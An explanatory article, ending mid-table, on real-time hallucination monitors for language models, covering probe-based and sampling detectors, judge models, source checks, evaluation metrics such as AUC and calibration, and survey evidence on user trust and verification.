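# Real-time hallucination monitoring for language models: scores, user trust and control

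## What a hallucination monitor does and why users would want one

A hallucination monitor estimates how likely it is that a language model made up what it wrote. It gives a hallucination score to a single word, a passage or a whole answer, either while the model is writing or just after. A higher score means the content is more likely to be invented. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write equally fluent text whether or not they have the facts, so readers can't easily tell from the prose what is invented.

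In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. It answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and said Kalai completed the work in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. The university is right, but the year was 2001 and the real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. The invented title is plausible for a thesis in that field, and nothing in the answer distinguishes the correct university from the wrong title and year.

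A monitor would leave the sentence as it is and attach scores to its parts. Suppose it gave "Carnegie Mellon" a score of 0.1, "2002" a score of 0.6 and the title 0.9. The chatbot could then shade the title, and someone compiling a bibliography would know which part to look up first. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a monitor of this kind. Their paper, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, shows its output on a long legal answer, with higher-scoring words in deeper yellow. The invented details it flagged included the location of an event, "at his residence in San Diego". A run of consecutive words like this is called a span. In a long answer, scores for individual spans matter more than a total score, because one date can be wrong when thirty others are right.

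### Two kinds of hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the Kalai paper, defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. The dissertation title fits this definition because it is false about the world. The word can also describe output that departs from a text supplied to the model, such as an article to summarise. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates factuality (correctness about the world) from faithfulness (agreement with the supplied text). In one of its examples, an article reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary says the FDA rejected it.

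Content can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. If the summary correctly named the vaccine's manufacturer but the article never mentioned it, the added words would be true but unsupported. A lawyer summarising a deposition would want such additions removed, but a student with a general question might welcome them. Here, hallucination means content that a model states as fact and that is either false or unsupported by the source supplied to it.

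A monitor's score means little unless the reader knows which kind of hallucination the monitor was built to detect. Software can check a summary against its source document, but checking a dissertation title requires some knowledge of facts outside the conversation. Obeso and colleagues built their monitor to detect fabricated names, dates and citations. They do not explicitly target text that contradicts a supplied document, so a low score from their monitor would be weak evidence that a summary is faithful to its source.

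### What the score is not

Designers use the term "factuality indicator" for anything on screen that helps a user judge how much to believe an answer. A displayed hallucination score is one such indicator, and people easily confuse it with several others.

Many chatbots carry a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. The notice is accurate, but it is identical under every answer, so it cannot help anyone decide which answer to check. According to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026), a research review from June 2026 found weak and mixed effects for hallucination warnings on chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as a bank or a hospital. The three experiments in *Always Check Important Information!* point the same way: the type of disclaimer made no difference to how people perceived scientific text written by AI. (That compares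 one disclaimer with another, so it does not quite prove that disclaimers do nothing.)

The model's own hedging comes closer, because a phrase like "I'm not sure, but" varies from answer to answer. But the model generates the hedge in the same way as the rest of the text, and often leaves it out. UC Irvine (2025) reported that ChatGPT and similar models did not, by default, indicate how confident they were, and that this could mislead users. Kalai and colleagues attribute this omission to the tests that developers use to grade models. Under the usual marking, a right answer earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten common benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

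One can also ask the model to rate its own confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a prompt that required an integer from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer was to be correct, and found that this number tracked the model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's correctness. A monitor might use such a self-rating as one input, but its builders still have to test the resulting score against answers they already know to be true or false.

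Finally, a list of sources gives the reader places to look, but no estimate of whether the answer matches them. The model may have misrepresented a source or made it up. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief citing six nonexistent cases, all generated by a language model. In a case like that, the citation itself needs a score because it is the hallucination.

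Some companies already show users hallucination scores. The manual for Fujitsu's *Hallucination Detection Feature* describes a number that rises towards 100 as an answer becomes more likely to contain falsehoods. It advises users to treat the number as a guide to whether they should confirm the facts elsewhere, and warns that the detector can be wrong. Another commercial product, described in Unique's *AI Answer Assessment*, shows a low, medium or high hallucination level instead of a number.

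### From score to action

In the strict sense, a real-time monitor scores each word as the model produces it. Obeso and colleagues do this with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The model already computes those activations, so the scoring takes almost no extra computation. The older method waits until the text is written, then breaks it into claims, searches for evidence and judges each claim in turn. A single sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches.

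In the loose sense, a monitor is real-time if the user gets the score before acting on the answer. Fujitsu's feature is real-time in this sense, since the user presses a button under a finished answer to get the score. That is soon enough for someone deciding whether to look up a thesis title, but too late to stop the model halfway through a sentence.

Whichever sense applies, a score has an effect only once the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the model in a product, chooses a threshold for acting on it. When a score exceeds the threshold, the product might display a highlight or a label. The user may or may not respond, and the last step is an action, such as the user correcting the bibliography or the system cutting the answer short. Sometimes the system acts without any response from the user, as in abstention, where it declines to answer because the score is too high.

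A monitor can fail to help the user at any of these steps. In the dissertation case, it might give the false title a score of only 0.4, or a score of 0.9 when the operator has set the threshold at 0.95. The highlight might be too pale to see on a phone, or the user might see it but be in too much of a hurry to act on it. The research review that TechRepublic describes divides the user's part into doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and changing what one does as a result. Most of the studies it covered measured reliance on the AI, and few measured doubt or checking directly. Evidence about one step is therefore poor evidence about the next, and a detector with excellent test results may still not help users.

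### How to read a monitor's test results

If ten of the 100 checkable details in a long answer are invented, the base rate is one in ten. The monitor flags every detail that scores above its threshold.

Suppose a text contains ten invented details and ninety correct ones. A monitor's recall is the share of invented details it flags, so if it catches seven of the ten, its recall is 70%. Its false positive rate is the share of correct details it flags by mistake, so if it flags nine of the ninety, the rate is 10%. It has then raised sixteen flags, nine of them on correct details. Lowering the threshold for flagging a detail can raise both rates but can't reduce either, so recall is of little use for judging a monitor without the false positive rate.

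AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen invented detail scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. If two invented details score 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the invented detail scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A standing notice would also get 0.5, because it in effect gives every answer the same score.

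AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Halving does destroy calibration, which is the match between the stated probabilities and what happens. If a monitor gives ten details a score of 30% and three turn out to be invented, it is calibrated at that level. Kalai and colleagues use the standard comparison with weather forecasts, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A user who reads "30%" on a screen will take it as a probability, but even a high AUC doesn't ensure that the score can be read that way.

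The best monitor that Obeso and colleagues trained for Llama 3.3 70B reached an AUC of 0.90 on long answers, with a recall of about 72% at a 10% false positive rate. They judged this performance insufficient for high-stakes use.

### Trust, reliance, acceptance and control

Trust is the user's belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "AI chatbots are dependable". The average was 3.43 on a seven-point scale.

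Reliance is a behaviour: whether the user follows the system's answer. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that trust and reliance do not rise and fall together, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A tired employee can distrust a chatbot and still paste its answer into a report. Appropriate reliance avoids both overreliance, which is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is ignoring it when it is right.

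Acceptance is willingness to use, keep using, share or recommend the system or its answers. Control is the power to decide what happens in response to a score. Users have some control if the product lets them choose how cautious it should be. The operator has more, because it sets the threshold and can block an answer.

Increased trust in a chatbot is a poor measure of whether its monitor helps users. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right. With a display that makes users feel better about everything, they follow all 100 answers, including the 20 wrong ones. Another display flags 25 answers, 15 of them wrong, and users set all 25 aside. They then follow only five wrong answers but lose ten right ones. They may well trust the chatbot less than before, but they are better off unless losing a right answer is worse for them than following a wrong one. An operator that wants people to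 keep coming back has a reason to prefer the first display.

The goal should be trust that matches what the system can do. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) call this calibrated trust, an idea they take from John Lee and Katrina See's work on automation. Overtrust exceeds the system's real abilities, and undertrust falls short of them. After an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend, in *When Should I Trust This?*, indicators that support well-calibrated expectations over ones that maximise trust.

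### Do users want one?

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults in May 2025, all of whom used a chatbot or similar AI system at least monthly. The survey asked how important it would be to know when the AI is not confident in its response, and the answers depended heavily on the topic.

| Subject | Share rating it important |
|---|---|
| Health or medical advice | 79% |
| Legal matters | 77% |
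| Financial planning | 72% |
| Everyday information | 59% |
| Relationships and family | 58% |
| Role-play, entertainment or games | 42% |

These respondents had some reason to care, since 81% recalled getting inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. Warren and colleagues report that 94.7% said they verify answers some of the time, while 39 respondents never did and 14 always did. "Some of the time" is a broad category, and people in it could still rely on some answers without checking them. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

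The way users check answers fits less well with the claim that they want a score. The most common methods were searching online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had written. Asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common. Users may reasonably doubt that a chatbot can grade itself, or perhaps it never occurs to them to ask, but the survey doesn't show which. It does show that people who call such information important seldom seek it out, which favours displaying a score automatically over putting it behind a button. Because calling something important in a survey takes no effort, 79% is best read as an upper limit on the share of people who would use a score.

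Between December 2024 and January 2025, Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, largely open questions about their experience with ChatGPT. When asked what might reduce hallucinations, several came up with the idea of a confidence score themselves. One wrote, "Some kind of probability score would be helpful." Participants also asked for two of the indicators that a score is meant to improve on: 20% wanted consistent citation of sources and 16% wanted clear warnings. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, and 82% of the chatbot users in the sample already knew what a hallucination was, so the wider public may be less likely to think of a score.

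Their answers also suggest that a monitor could help most with errors that look plausible. About two thirds of the users had encountered hallucinations, and more than half of those said they recognised them mainly by poor content, such as inconsistent or wrong answers. That method catches obvious errors but misses the kind described in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), such as plausible citations and mostly correct summaries. The article's examples include made-up or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality. Some of Ryser's participants said they always verify what a chatbot writes, but then admitted to accepting its summaries without checking them.

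## How the score is computed as the answer is written

A monitor that relied on how an answer reads would miss the same plausible errors that users miss, so it needs other evidence. This can be the probability the model gave each word, a second answer to the same question, another model, a source document, or the model's internal activations. These differ greatly in how much computation they need, and only the word probabilities and activations let the monitor score a word before the model writes the next one.

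### Token probabilities

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one. Perplexity, the simplest score, is one divided by the probability of the picked token. It is about 1.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 20 for a token with probability 0.05. Entropy uses the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Its formula is H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), where p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and large when many tokens share it.

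Both numbers are by-products of generation, so they add no delay and almost no computation. However, many commercial interfaces to language models don't return token probabilities. A monitor also needs a rule for combining the token values into a score for the whole answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) offer two such rules in their software toolkit, UQLM: taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or taking the lowest single probability. In their tests on Gemini 1.0 Pro, the lowest probability did very well on one set of factual questions but ranked near the bottom on school mathematics.

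A low probability can mean that the model is uncertain about the fact, or just that the same fact could be worded differently. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *SPANUQ* with the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901". The year should be 1903, but "physicist", which is correct, also gets a middling score because other words could easily have come next.

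The opposite failure, a wrong answer to which the model assigns high probability, is more serious for a monitor. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that hallucinated and well-founded answers had nearly the same average token probability, and that using this average to detect hallucinations worked barely better than guessing.

### Repeated samples

Sampling methods ask the model the same question several more times and measure how far the answers agree. A fact the model has learned should appear every time, while an invented detail should change between answers. The crudest version counts the samples that match the original answer word for word, so it treats harmless rephrasing as disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the samples by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups.

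Suppose a model answers the question about Kalai's dissertation ten times, and the titles fall into groups of five, three and two. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. Ten different titles would give 2.30, and the same title ten times would give 0.

None of this requires access to the model's internals, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that it takes 10 to 20 times as much computation as ordinary generation. Long answers need even more, because each detail needs its own samples. To get a semantic entropy for one name or date, Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before it, let the model continue ten times, and used GPT-4.1 to decide which continuations meant the same thing. At that rate, an answer with a hundred details needs a thousand continuations. With Llama-3.3-70B, the method reached an AUC of 0.81 on trivia questions but only 0.71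 on long answers, where perplexity did about as well without extra samples.

### A second model as judge

A judge is a language model that receives the question and the answer and returns a verdict. UQLM's prompt allows three replies ("Correct", "Incorrect" and "I am not sure"), which UQLM converts to scores of 1, 0 and 0.5. Judging an answer takes one more call to a model, either the one that wrote the answer or a different one.

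The published results for judges are mostly poor, though some are old. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests on a set of arithmetic problems, the best judge had an AUC of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a score based on semantic entropy. Their judges were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are several generations behind current models, and Bouchard and Chauhan expected newer ones to do better.

Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether particular sentences in their own answers contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the models for this task barely helped. Part of the problem is that models tend to agree with the claims they are asked about. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B about its own claims, it favoured "True" for 93.8% of them, so its answers barely distinguished one claim from another. *Grounding Probes* (2026)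 reports that a Llama 3.1 8B judge scored 0.418, worse than guessing, and attributes this to a prompt that had not been tuned for that model.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses stronger judges, such as GPT-5, to test a cheaper detector. It treats their verdicts as correct, but uses them only on small samples because they are expensive. A judge that can also search the web is in an even better position to check an answer, but it is slower.

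### Checking against a supplied source

When the user has supplied a document, the monitor can check whether it supports the answer. The simplest checks count how many phrases or names in the answer are missing from the document. They take very little compute, but they miss answers that contradict the document using only its own words.

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, built a set of 2,000 short stories to test this. In one example, a bald character goes for a haircut. They measured detectors by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are right) and has a maximum of 1. Comparing phrases gave an F1 of 0.66, and comparing names gave 0.55.

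Their own detector passes the source and the continuation through a separate "observer" model and reads that model's activations at the final full stop. It scored 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news summaries and 0.75 on the stories, which rose to 0.84 with a larger observer. The news scores probably overstate its performance, because GPT-4.1 had inserted the errors on request, and these may be easier to detect than errors a model makes when it summarises normally.

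RAGTruth is a harder test, made up of answers that models wrote from retrieved documents and in which human annotators marked the errors. Results on it conflict. *Grounding Probes* reports an AUC of 0.894 for a probe on an observer model, and 0.924 when the probe is combined with another detector. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried 22 methods and concluded that none scored above 0.57, although their results table lists one at 0.78.

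The small training set may explain some of the gap, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu took 500 answers and kept a fifth for testing. It can't explain all of it, because probes trained on equally few answers from another collection did well. Some of the 0.894 also comes from telling error-prone tasks and models apart from reliable ones. The average over the separate tasks is 0.859. An operator whose product summarises documents would be unwise to rely on either paper without a test on its own documents.

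Even an accurate source check misses errors in the source itself: if the answer repeats them faithfully, the score stays low.

### Inside the probe of Obeso and colleagues

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called the activations or hidden state. In Llama-3.3-70B the list has 8,192 entries. A linear probe turns the list for token i into a hallucination score:

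p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

Here h_i is the list of activations, w is an equally long list of weights, and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. The sigmoid function, σ, then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12. A linear probe needs no other extra computation. Obeso and colleagues read the activations about 95% of the way through the layers.

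Learning w and b requires text in which someone has marked the hallucinations, and producing this was the expensive part. The researchers started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 factual prompts, and wrote about ten times as many new ones. The new prompts covered specialised topics, notable people, research that needed citations, and landmark court cases. They asked for as many specific details as possible, which gave the models many chances to hallucinate.

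Claude Sonnet 4 then used web search to check the names, dates, quantities and citations in each answer. It labelled each one as supported, not supported, or impossible to verify with the available information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucination. They discarded any label whose text did not appear word for word in the answer, because the labelling model sometimes hallucinated too. For Llama-3.3-70B, the final training set had about 25,000 answers from five models, including short trivia answers.

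The labels cover whole spans, but the probe scores single tokens, and in a span such as "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are wrong. During training, a loss function measures how bad the probe's scores are. The usual one, cross-entropy, is −ln p for a token labelled as hallucinated and −ln(1 − p) for one labelled as correct, where p is the token's score. If the four tokens of "born in 2002" scored 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the average loss would be about 1.58, mostly because of low scores on tokens that contain no error.

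So the researchers added a second penalty that depends only on the highest score in the span. For the same scores, the highest is 0.9 and the penalty is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, so one high score in a hallucinated span is enough to keep it small. If the date were correct, the penalty would be −ln 0.1, or 2.30, so every score in a correct span has to stay low. Training starts with the token-by-token penalty, which gives a steadier signal early on, and gradually shifts to the highest-score penalty. Tokens inside labelled spans count ten times as much as the rest, because the many unlabelled tokens would otherwise outweigh them.

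In testing, a span's score is again the highest score of any token in it. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B, with recall measured at a 10% false positive rate.

| Method | Long answers: AUC | Long answers: recall | Medical answers: AUC | Trivia: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
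| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The medical column is the most encouraging because neither probe was trained on those prompts. The trivia column deserves less weight because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right or wrong on all five attempts, excluding those it answered inconsistently. Both probes also reached AUCs of about 0.87 on competition mathematics, although their training data consisted of names, dates and similar details, so they seem to detect something about correctness in general.

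Transfer from trivia to long answers was weaker. On a smaller Llama model, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and more trivia did not narrow the gap. The expensive labelling of long answers is therefore hard to avoid.

### How good are the labels?

These results measure agreement with Claude's labels, which contain errors. A human annotator independently checked 50 spans and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a larger test, Obeso and colleagues had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 false details, then ran the labelling procedure on the result. The procedure caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details.

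A false positive rate of 15.8% can put many correct details among those labelled as hallucinations. Suppose an answer has 1,000 details, 200 of them invented. At Claude's true and false positive rates, about 161 invented details and 126 correct ones would be labelled as hallucinations, so more than two in five of those labels would be wrong. The real proportion depends on how often the model invents things, and the researchers think Wikipedia facts are easier to verify than most. Still, a probe trained on such labels learns partly to recognise details that are obscure or hard to find online. The 72% recall is also hard to interpret, because some of the probe's apparent misses will be true details that Claude failed to confirm, and some of its apparent false alarms will be errors that Claude missed.

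Labelling the test data with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, raised the measured AUC by only about 0.01. This is some evidence that the results don't depend much on the choice of labeller, though two Claude models may well make the same mistakes.

### What the adapters do to the model

The better of the two probes in the table uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices, called adapters, to a model's layers while the original parameters stay fixed. Obeso and colleagues train the adapters together with the probe, so the activations change in ways that make hallucinations easier to detect. Because the model also generates its answers from these activations, the adapters change the answers too, while a linear probe alone does not.

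To limit the change, the researchers add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × penalty

λ sets the weight of the penalty. The recommended version of the penalty uses KL divergence, which compares the adapted model's next-token probabilities, q, with the original model's, p. It is the sum of q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)) over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models agree, and about 0.37 if the original splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the adapted model splits it 90 to 10.

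The researchers measured the side effects on Llama-3.1-8B. In the table below, the win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's, and MMLU is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Setting | Detection AUC | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0.854 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.894 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Adapters, light penalty on predicting text (λ = 0.01) | 0.894 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
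| Adapters, KL penalty (λ = 0.5) | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

With the KL penalty, the adapters keep nearly all of their advantage in detection without visibly damaging the model's answers. With the light penalty in the third row, which was the default in most of the study's experiments, the answers get worse. The AUC of 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B therefore probably comes from a model with degraded answers. The KL penalty lowered the smaller model's AUC by only 0.004, so the larger model may not lose much either, but an operator should measure detection and answer quality in the same configuration.

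Some of the changes might be welcome. In one example, the original Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave the wrong name for a referee. With lightly penalised adapters, it still gave a wrong name but added that it could not confirm it. This evidence is anecdotal, and the researchers saw such behaviour only when the probe read the last layer.

### Do more elaborate probes help?

A linear probe is a very simple classifier, so several groups have tried to improve on it. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced it with a small neural network and report that AUC on long answers rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but recall at a 10% false positive rate rose only from 69% to 70%. They also report identical figures for AUC and accuracy, which suggests an error in one of them.

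In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) fed the activations of every layer into the probe at once. This raised the AUC on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.678 to 0.690, but plain entropy scored higher, at 0.697. Across the twelve pairings of model and dataset in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), a non-linear probe never differed from a linear one by more than 0.01.

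The choice of test data makes a far larger difference. That last paper also reports that probes beat sampling methods by an AUC of at least 0.367 in every pairing, with a median gap of 0.453. Because AUC cannot exceed 1, the best sampling method must have scored below 0.55 in at least half of the pairings. Obeso and colleagues got 0.81 on trivia from semantic entropy, a sampling method, so the gap probably reflects the test data as well as the methods.

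Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of the six datasets they examined include the correct answer or the hallucinated one in the text that the model reads, so a detector can succeed by comparing wording. On one of them, HaluEval, a crude text comparison with no access to any model reached an AUC of 0.98. Their own probe scored 0.96 there, then fell to 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers.

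The basic idea of training a probe on labelled answers held up. Across twelve open models with up to 72 billion parameters, such probes averaged about 0.88 on HaluBench, where the models answer freely, and about 0.7 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Most methods that don't use labels were close to guessing on both. The 0.88 may be somewhat inflated, because the crude text comparison scored 0.77 on HaluBench and wording could therefore account for part of the probes' score. Model size made little difference on HaluBench, but scores on TruthfulQA tended to be higher for larger models. The study did not cover any closed commercial models because outsiders cannot read their activations.

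### Finding the spans, and scoring before the first word

Obeso and colleagues' probe scores every token but doesn't mark where one detail ends and the next begins. In their tests, they took each detail's span from the labels. A live product has no labels, so it must either shade individual tokens or find the spans another way.

SpanUQ, Zhang and colleagues' system, finds the spans itself. It is a small network of about 25 million parameters that reads three middle layers of a model, and it adds less than 3% to the model's processing time. It has 32 slots, each of which can hold a span's start, end and score, so an answer with a hundred details would have to be processed in pieces. Because the network works over the whole answer's token sequence, it suits a finished answer better than one still being written.

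To create SpanUQ's training labels, the model writes one main answer and then 20 more to the same prompt. A judge splits the main answer into claims and notes which of the samples support or contradict each one, ignoring samples that don't mention it. If nine samples support a claim and three contradict it, the label is 3/12, or 0.25. The sampling takes a lot of compute but happens only once, during training. Afterwards, SpanUQ predicts the label from a single answer. Across five models, its AUC against these labels was 0.91 to 0.94, which measures only how well it predicts disagreement between samples.

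In a separate test of factual accuracy, human annotators judged 2,000 spans from Qwen3-14B and found 18.6% of them wrong. Discarding the fifth of the spans with the highest SpanUQ scores lowered the error rate among the rest to 10.5%. If the test covered all 2,000 spans, the 400 discarded ones included about 204 of the 372 errors. That is a real gain, but about half of the discarded spans were correct.

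Another method, *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026), gives a score before the model starts its answer. It inserts a few trainable vectors, often about five, into the model's input, where they act like extra words that no person could type. Training adjusts these vectors and a linear probe together and leaves the model fixed. Since the vectors change the activations, an operator that wants to keep the answers unaffected would need a separate pass through the model to get the score.

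With Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, the vectors raised the AUC of a probe that reads the finished answer from 0.755 to 0.868 on trivia and from 0.737 to 0.838 on medical exam questions. Even when the method ran before the model had written anything, it beat an ordinary linear probe on the finished answer in eight of nine tests. A product could use this early warning to look something up or decline to answer before the user sees any text. However, the warning can't identify which detail will be wrong, so it is better suited to short questions than to long reports.

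The detector also depends on the kind of question it was trained on. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of their three datasets and tested on the third, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.63. Obeso and colleagues got good medical results, but their test moved from one kind of long factual answer to another, a much smaller change than from trivia to arithmetic.

### Combining several scores

UQLM can combine any set of scores into a weighted average, s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, with weights that add up to 1, so an operator doesn't have to choose a single detector. Its scores measure confidence, so a higher score means a hallucination is less likely. If token probability gives 0.9, agreement among samples gives 0.4 and a judge gives 0.5, then weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 produce a confidence of 0.52, or a hallucination score of 1 − 0.52 = 0.48.

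To set the weights, the operator needs answers from its own model that someone has graded as right or wrong. The software then either searches for the weights that give the best AUC and picks a threshold afterwards, or searches for both together.

The gains from combining scores are modest. On F1, the combination that Bouchard and Chauhan tuned for Gemini beat the best single score on one of six question sets, tied on two and fell slightly short on three. The comparison is a little unfair to the combination, because the best single score was picked in hindsight and changed from set to set. The combination is a safe choice for an operator that doesn't know which score will suit its questions, but it requires computing every component score.

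Combining detectors also helps only if they capture different information. Adding a separate detector to the probe in *Grounding Probes* improved results on RAGTruth, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that stacking four of their own detectors did no better than using the best one alone.

### Real names in false relations

A statement can be false even when every name in it is real. Obeso and colleagues' collected spans include the claim that the US Senate never ratified something "due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The Senate and Jackson are both real, so if the claim is false, the error may lie in the words "due to", with no invented name or date for the probe to detect.

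The labelling covers part of this problem. Claude had to check whether each detail was right in its sentence, so a real date attached to the wrong event counts as a hallucination. When the error wasn't in any single detail, Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase. But half of the labelled spans are at most five tokens long and nine in ten are at most thirteen, so the probe was trained on few phrases of this kind. The researchers call relational errors the core limitation of their approach. They report results by type of detail, such as people and dates, but not separately for false relations.

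Scores computed during writing can't reflect later text, because a token's activations depend only on the text before it. If the second half of a sentence makes the first half misleading, the tokens in the first half keep their low scores.

Methods that check a source have the same weakness, as the example of the bald man's haircut shows. All the detectors that O'Neill and colleagues tested did worse on the stories than on the news summaries. In principle, SpanUQ should handle this better because its spans can be whole claims, but its labels depend on the model contradicting itself.

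### Errors the model repeats

Language models sometimes give the same wrong answer each time they are asked a question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) call an error self-consistent if fifteen further samples all mean the same as the original wrong answer. They used four models and two sets of questions to compare how well detectors separate correct answers from self-consistent errors and from errors that vary between samples.

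| Method | AUC, errors that vary | AUC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probe trained on similar questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy often does worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors. These errors have an entropy of about zero by definition, while some correct answers vary a little, so the correct answers look more suspicious than the wrong ones. Such errors can be common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong.

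SpanUQ has the same problem, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. When all 20 samples repeat the same falsehood, its label is 0, so SpanUQ is trained to give that falsehood a low score. Labels based on fact-checking, like those of Obeso and colleagues, avoid this problem. But Tan and colleagues also trained their probes on correctness, and the probes still did worse on errors that were the same in every sample. The model's activations seem to contain less evidence of an error when the model is consistently wrong.

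Using larger models may not reduce self-consistent errors, which monitors are worst at catching. In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that vary across repeated answers became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If newer models follow the same pattern, self-consistent errors will make up a growing share of their mistakes.

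A second model may help detect self-consistent errors because it tends to make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations as well, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This raised the AUC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93, but it requires running another model. Self-consistent errors were still harder to detect than inconsistent ones in all eight tests.

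## From raw score to warning: calibration, thresholds and false alarms

A second model can improve the ranking of answers, but a user sees one score at a time and can't learn from a good ranking what 0.7 means. Zhang and colleagues found this problem with Qwen3-4B, the smallest model they tested. Their detector, SpanUQ, can combine its span scores into one score for the whole answer. For Qwen3-4B, these scores ranked answers well, with an AUC of 0.936, but were about 0.2 too high on average, so an answer that should have scored 0.1 would typically get 0.3. AUC doesn't reflect this error because it depends only on the order of the scores.

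Training can also distort a detector's scores. Obeso and colleagues used detail-heavy prompts and gave extra weight to labelled spans. These choices help a probe learn to find hallucinations, but they can make its scores less accurate as estimates of the error rates in ordinary answers.

### Measuring calibration

To test calibration, an operator needs spans that someone has already marked as right or wrong. The operator sorts them into bands by score, then compares the average score in each band with the share of spans that were wrong. The result is a reliability table like this one, which uses invented figures for 1,000 spans.

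| Score band | Spans | Average score | Share wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 0.10 | 4% | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 200 | 0.35 | 15% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 120 | 0.65 | 45% | 0.20 |
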